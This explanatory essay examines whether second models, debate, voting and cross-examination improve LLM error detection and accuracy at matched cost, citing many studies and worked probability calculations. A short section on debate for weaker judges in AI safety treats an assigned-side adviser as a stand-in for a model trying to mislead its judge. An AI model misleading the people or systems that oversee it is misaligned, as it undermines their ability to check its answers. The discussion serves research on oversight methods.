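Two independent checkers that each miss 20 percent of errors both miss $0.2\times0.2=4$ percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss $0.04+0.5\times0.2\times0.8=12$ percent. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 200. An independent second checker would catch 160 of those, but a correlated one would catch only 80.

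Even models with nothing in common can tend to miss the same questions, because some questions are harder for all of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 1.6 percent of the questions were answered wrong by all 15 models. If each model were wrong 30 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all 15 would be wrong on about one question in 70 million.

When both models are wrong, comparing their answers can still reveal an error if the answers differ. On the Colombian questions, though, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. That figure may be somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one or two models got wrong. A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The vote weighted weak and strong models equally, so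 shared errors may not be the only reason it did worse.

An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), compared such agreement with chance. It covered 37 models and the 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that all of them got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among nine wrong options, about 23 percent of them would be expected to pick the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly from 23 to 100 percent across the questions, which implies an average of around 60. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, in which case models that agreed on the right answer would seem to share a mistake.

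Choosing a model from another company doesn't guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87 percent, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong, so a second model may become less useful as an independent check as models improve. The surest way to choose an examiner is to test how many of the target's known errors it catches.

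### What a weaker examiner can find

A weaker model can be the better second checker if its errors are different enough. For two checkers with different miss rates, the share of errors that both miss is

$$q_1q_2+\rho\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}.$$

Suppose the first checker misses 10 percent of errors. If a second checker also misses 10 percent, and its misses have a correlation of 0.8 with the first checker's, 8.2 percent of errors go undetected by both. If the second checker is much weaker and misses 40 percent, but the correlation is 0.2, 6.9 percent go undetected.

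A verifier that is weaker than the target raises false alarms. Suppose the target is right 95 percent of the time and the verifier 70 percent, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They then disagree on 33.5 percent of questions, and the target is wrong in about 15 percent of those cases, compared with 5 percent of all questions. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to check the target's answer but not to reject it, because the answer is still probably right.

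The results of Xue and colleagues fit this calculation. Weaker verifiers still improved the detection of Llama-3-70B's errors, but one such as Llama-2-13B worked best when called on an intermediate share of questions. Calling it more often reversed too many correct judgments based on the target's own consistency. Goel and colleagues found that adding two weaker models to the ones they sampled raised F1 for single sentences from 49.2 to 50.9 but lowered F1 for whole answers from 65.1 to 64.7. Adding a stronger model instead did no better.

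Voting has the same problem. On GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Goel and colleagues compared a vote among one model's own answers with a vote across several models. Voting across models raised the score for Llama 4 Maverick from 67.7 to 73.7 percent but lowered it for Claude 4 Sonnet, the stronger of the two when each answers once, from 73.2 to 71.2 percent. The loss is only four questions, but a strong model has less to gain from adding other models' votes.

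A weak examiner is more reliable when it doesn't have to know the answer, as with AuditDM's small auditor, which relied on other models for the verdict. Checking an answer can also take far less ability than producing one. A program that only tests whether $V-E+F=2$ could have caught the contradiction in ChatGPT's figures for the octahedron.

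## Do two models do better than one at the same cost?

A second model can catch errors that the first one misses, but it requires more model calls. A single model could use those calls to answer again or check its own work. Whether the second model is worth the extra calls depends on what the pair is meant to improve, and papers often treat three different gains together.

If the second model is meant to help find more errors, the fair control is to ask one model the same question as many times as the pair makes calls, and to flag answers where its samples disagree. If the goal is a better final answer, the control is a vote over repeated samples, or self-refinement with the same number of calls. If the goal is a better model after training, the control is further training on the same data. One gain doesn't guarantee another. In the relabelling experiments of Chen, Su and colleagues, models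 rejected false steps more often, but their final answers did not improve.

| Method | Gain | Control used | Control missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | More errors found | "Are you sure?", "I don't know" and token probabilities | A vote over repeated answers with as many calls |
| AutoDetect | More errors found, and a better model after training | Three other sources of questions, with the same training settings | Ordinary questions known to have GPT-4's answers |
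| SPIN | A better model after training | Another epoch of SFT, and DPO | Well-tuned SFT with the same computing time |

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-examination could be costly because it requires many calls. Cost is less of a problem for AutoDetect. Cheng and colleagues report that PAIR was three times as expensive as the other methods. Later papers added the control missing from the SPIN paper, and most of SPIN's advantage over SFT disappeared.

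### What one model can do with the extra calls

A well-known way for a model to check itself is *Self-Refine* (2023). One model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, and can repeat the cycle. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback.

Chain-of-verification, also from 2023, is closer to cross-examination. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers them and revises the draft. It can answer the questions without the draft in its context, whereas Cohen and colleagues' examinee always has its claim in context. Comparing the two methods would help show whether cross-examination benefits from the examiner's role or just from the extra questions.

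A single call to a reasoning model often includes some rechecking, which has changed what counts as a fair control. Kang and colleagues found that this rechecking mostly confirms the first answer. But the pooled gains that Stav and colleagues measured in 2026 show that the negative result of 2023 no longer holds in general.

Self-correction can also do as well as debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the strongest method overall was isolated self-correction, where the copies revise their answers without seeing the others'. A single long answer did about as well as debate or better, with far fewer tokens. On a set of hard MMLU questions, a Qwen model scored 66.7 percent with 619 tokens when told to work carefully, try several approaches and verify the result, while debate scored 60.7 percent with 17,401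 tokens. But the instruction to verify lowered a Ministral model's score on hard arithmetic problems from 24.7 to 18.7 percent.

Using all the available tokens for one long answer isn't always best. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate among copies of Falcon3-7B scored 91.4 percent on GSM8K, compared with 81.5 percent for a single chain of reasoning. The single chain was allowed 8,192 tokens but stopped improving at about 274. Voting over independent answers produced about the same gain as debate, without the copies seeing each other's answers. At six token limits, debate and voting were never more than 0.7 points apart, and every difference was within the margin of error.

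*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one model with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving each system the same number of thinking tokens. In its version of debate, two debaters answer and criticise each other, and another model call combines the results. With 100 thinking tokens, debate averaged 37.0 percent and the single model 29.0, but Tran and Kiela consider that budget too small for useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, debate averaged 38.0 percent and the single model 39.0.

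The averages combine very different results from individual models. At 500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 38.3 percent alone and 32.0 percent in debate on MuSiQue, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0 percent alone and 66.0 percent in debate on FRAMES, another set of multi-step questions. The Gemini budgets may not have been equal in practice, because Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini call produced much less visible thinking than it was allowed, while several calls together produced more.

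### Debate against a vote

The most direct test of debate is to compare a vote on the models' first answers with the result after they have debated. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) did this with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common sense. The vote needed five calls, and two rounds of debate brought the total to fifteen.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared three copies of a model answering in three rounds with one model answering nine times independently, so each method used nine calls. They tested 23 open models on 100 questions from each of four tasks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, measured tokens as well as calls, using 250 questions from MMLU-Pro.

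| Experiment | Calls for vote / debate | One answer (%) | Vote (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 5 / 15 | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 5 / 15 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 9 / 9 | 80.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 / 15 | – | 58.1 | 56.7 |

Debate beat a single answer in the first three rows, but a vote did at least as well as debate in all four. The size of the gap depends on the tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99 percent and debate scored 76. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2 and debate 73.4. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vote still led by about 2.5 points without arithmetic.

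Equal numbers of calls don't mean equal costs, because debaters have to read each other's answers. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, the two methods wrote almost the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would cost as much as a debate between $K$ agents over $T$ rounds:

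$$KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r,$$

where $r$ is the share of the tokens in an independent call that belong to the answer rather than the prompt. It assumes that each agent reads only the previous round. With three agents, three rounds and $r=0.5$, a debate of nine calls costs as much as $9+2\times3\times2\times0.5=15$ independent answers.

A comparison can also be unfair to debate. Five of the reasoning models in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment wrote so much that the transcripts filled their context windows, the amount of text a model can process at once. The models then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate was 1.8 points behind voting before the researchers fixed this, and the difference was 0.06 points afterwards.

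Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems. Five of them reported results for both a single answer and a sampled baseline, such as a vote. In these five studies, the multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline. Many of those 53 leads over a single answer were small enough to be chance.

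Across eight of the studies, multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 points below baselines that used sampling or matched resources, and they tied or trailed in 74 percent of comparisons. The deficit was smaller, at 1.2 points, where the baseline had a matched resource such as thinking tokens. The ninth study, with only two comparisons, favoured multi-agent systems by 2 points. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages don't show how often multi-agent systems help in general.

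### Why exchange alone may not help

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

Suppose each of five agents has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right 60 percent of the time. On average, three of the five answers will be right. If every agent sees all five answers, including its own, and each answer adds 1 to the matching weight, its expected weights become 6 and 4, and its expected chance of being right is still 60 percent. A process whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. An individual debate can move towards the right answer or away from it, but these movements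 cancel out on average.

Voting has an advantage over debate because it counts the answers before they influence one another. Five independent answers that are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority 68 percent of the time. If the agents debated until they all agreed, and their average accuracy stayed the same, the group would be right only 60 percent of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's results show this kind of loss, with all five agents agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4 percent of questions after debate, compared with 2.4 percent for five independent answers.

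The proof assumes that agents count answers without reading the reasons, so a sound argument is no more persuasive than a bad one. That assumption nearly guarantees the conclusion. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay roughly flat. But Ferreira and colleagues found that 7.6 percent of agents' answers changed from wrong to right, while 4.0 percent went from right to wrong. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. Debate can therefore improve the average answer, but in these experiments voting among independent answers helped as much with the same number of calls.

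A slightly more general model shows when the average should rise. Let $p$ be the agents' accuracy, $u$ the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a round, and $v$ the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the expected change as

$$(1-p)u-pv,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is below $u/(u+v)$. If $u=0.2$ and $v=0.1$, the threshold is two thirds. Agents that start at 50 percent rise to 55 in one round, but agents that start at 80 percent fall to 76, because more of them have a right answer to lose. A reliable outside check could prevent most of the changes from right to wrong, which would bring $v$ close to zero and the threshold close to 100 percent.

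### Do different information and outside checks change the result?

Defenders of multi-agent systems can reply that every agent in these experiments got the same question and had no way to check the answer. If the agents have different information, or a program can test their proposals, discussion between them could add something that collecting repeated answers can't.

To test the part about information, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for each question among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Every copy saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong option, and two of six others that together favoured the right option. No copy had enough evidence to settle the question alone, but the group had all of it. Guessing among the four options would score 25 percent.

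| Method | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Vote over 5 answers, one from each agent | 7.7 |
| Vote over 30 answers from the separate agents | 1.0 |
| Debate between the five agents | 18.2 |
| Debate with messages taken from other questions | 24.8 |
| One answer from a model with all the evidence | 92.5 |

Debate clearly beat the 30-answer vote, which used almost as many tokens. More votes made the result worse because most agents favoured the same wrong option. But debate did no better than sending the agents irrelevant messages, which apparently helped by distracting them from that option. When an agent and its four peers all named the wrong option, the agent changed its answer 4.4 percent of the time in real debate and 63 percent of the time with irrelevant messages.

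The agents mostly failed to share what they knew. All five agents mentioned every private criterion they held in only 6 percent of questions. A stronger model might do better, although DeepSeek-R1-14B answered all 50 questions correctly when the evidence was together and none when it was split. Agents with different information can therefore gain from talking, but only if they share that information and use it.

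Where one model can read all the evidence, giving it everything is much cheaper. It took 777 tokens here, compared with 23,604 for the debate. Tran and Kiela make the same point with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If $C$ is everything a single model can read, $M$ the messages that agents write from it and $Y$ the right answer, then

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can't contain more information about the answer than the text they came from. This doesn't prove that a single model will do better in practice, because real models overlook relevant passages in long or noisy texts. Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent systems to become competitive in such cases.

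There is less evidence on outside checks. Choi and colleagues ran a version of debate in which an agent that gave the right answer kept it for all later rounds. With five rounds, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from about 71 to 83 percent, compared with 77 percent for voting. The experiment shows how much accuracy debate loses when agents abandon right answers, but not that debate is the best use of a perfect check, because the vote didn't have one. A single model with the same check could keep sampling until it produced an answer that passed.

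*The Interaction Tax* (2026) gives single models access to the check, a program that scores every proposed solution to its 11 optimisation tasks. Its single-model methods include picking the best of several samples, Self-Refine and a search guided by the program's scores. Showing agents one another's full solutions helped teams of copies of one model but hurt teams of different models, apparently because the exchange made their solutions less varied. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a smaller test on 80 Python problems with split information and a program to check the code. Debate scored 8.7 points higher than debate with irrelevant messages, but the 95 percent interval runs from −1.3 to 18.8 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

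Debate also fails to beat voting when the models differ. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same models. Debate scored 1.04 points lower on average. Mixed teams overturned 63.7 percent of their wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams made up of copies of one model. The vote still did slightly better, so most of the benefit of combining different models came from pooling their answers.

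### Two debaters or a single adviser?

When debate is meant to help a weaker judge, as in AI safety, a single adviser with the same information is a more relevant control than a vote among the debaters. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both published experiments in 2024 that tested debate with weaker judges. According to Ferreira and colleagues, this line of work finds the clearest gains where the participants have unequal information. In those cases, a debate may give the judge information that it couldn't get by reasoning for longer.

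Whether two debaters beat one adviser also depends on whether the adviser chooses its side. Suppose the judge can't check anything and believes whatever a lone adviser claims. If the researchers assign the adviser a side at random, the judge will be right 50 percent of the time. If the adviser chooses its side and is right 90 percent of the time, the judge will be too. A debate that leads the judge to the right answer 80 percent of the time would look very successful compared with the assigned adviser and harmful compared with the one that chose.

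The assigned adviser is a reasonable stand-in for a model that might be trying to mislead the judge, and the free adviser is a reasonable stand-in for one that is honest but fallible. An experiment that uses only the assigned adviser can't show that debate is better than asking an honest model for its opinion. Debate also needs at least twice as many model calls if each debater writes as much as the adviser.

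### Twelve calls: a vote or a cross-examination?

Twelve calls are roughly what one cross-examination costs when ChatGPT examines itself. The same budget buys a vote over twelve independent answers.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability $p$. The vote picks the more common of the twelve answers and breaks ties at random. Cross-examination starts with one answer and switches to the other if the examiner rejects it. If the examiner rejects a share $d$ of false claims and a share $a$ of true ones, the final answer is right with probability

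$$p(1-a)+(1-p)d.$$

The table uses two pairs of rejection rates from Cohen and colleagues' experiments. ChatGPT rejected 70.7 percent of false claims and 2.9 percent of true ones on LAMA. GPT-3 rejected 69.1 percent of false claims and 28.7 percent of true ones on PopQA.

| Chance that one answer is right (%) | Vote of twelve (%) | Cross-examination, LAMA rates (%) | Cross-examination, PopQA rates (%) |
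|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | nearly 100 | 94 | 71 |
| 60 | 75 | 87 | 70 |
| 40 | 25 | 81 | 70 |
| 10 | nearly 0 | 73 | 69 |

Voting is more accurate than cross-examination when the model usually gets the question right, because even a good examiner sometimes rejects a true claim. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, the result depends on the examiner. An examiner that rejects 10 percent of true claims must catch more than about 53 percent of false ones for cross-examination to beat the vote. If the model is right 40 percent of the time, the vote is less accurate than the model's first answer, so cross-examination would beat it even if the examiner accepted every claim.

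The bottom rows overstate how well cross-examination works, because we can't expect the same rejection rates to hold for every question. When a model is wrong nine times out of ten, its answers under questioning may well support the false claim, as they did with the octahedron.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so when cross-examination rejects an answer, it doesn't reveal the right one. The model would need more calls to find a replacement, while a vote already provides one. This disadvantage disappears if the aim is only to flag doubtful claims. Cross-examination should then do best on errors that the model repeats every time but contradicts when asked something related. The calls also differ in length, since each step of a cross-examination has to include the earlier questions and answers.

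Choosing between voting and cross-examination for each question would make sense, but it requires knowing in advance which method suits the question. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tried this for debate, using three initial answers to decide whether to hold one. On average, debate beat voting only slightly, because many of its wins and losses cancelled out. The three answers helped identify questions on which debate would do no harm, but not those on which it would help.
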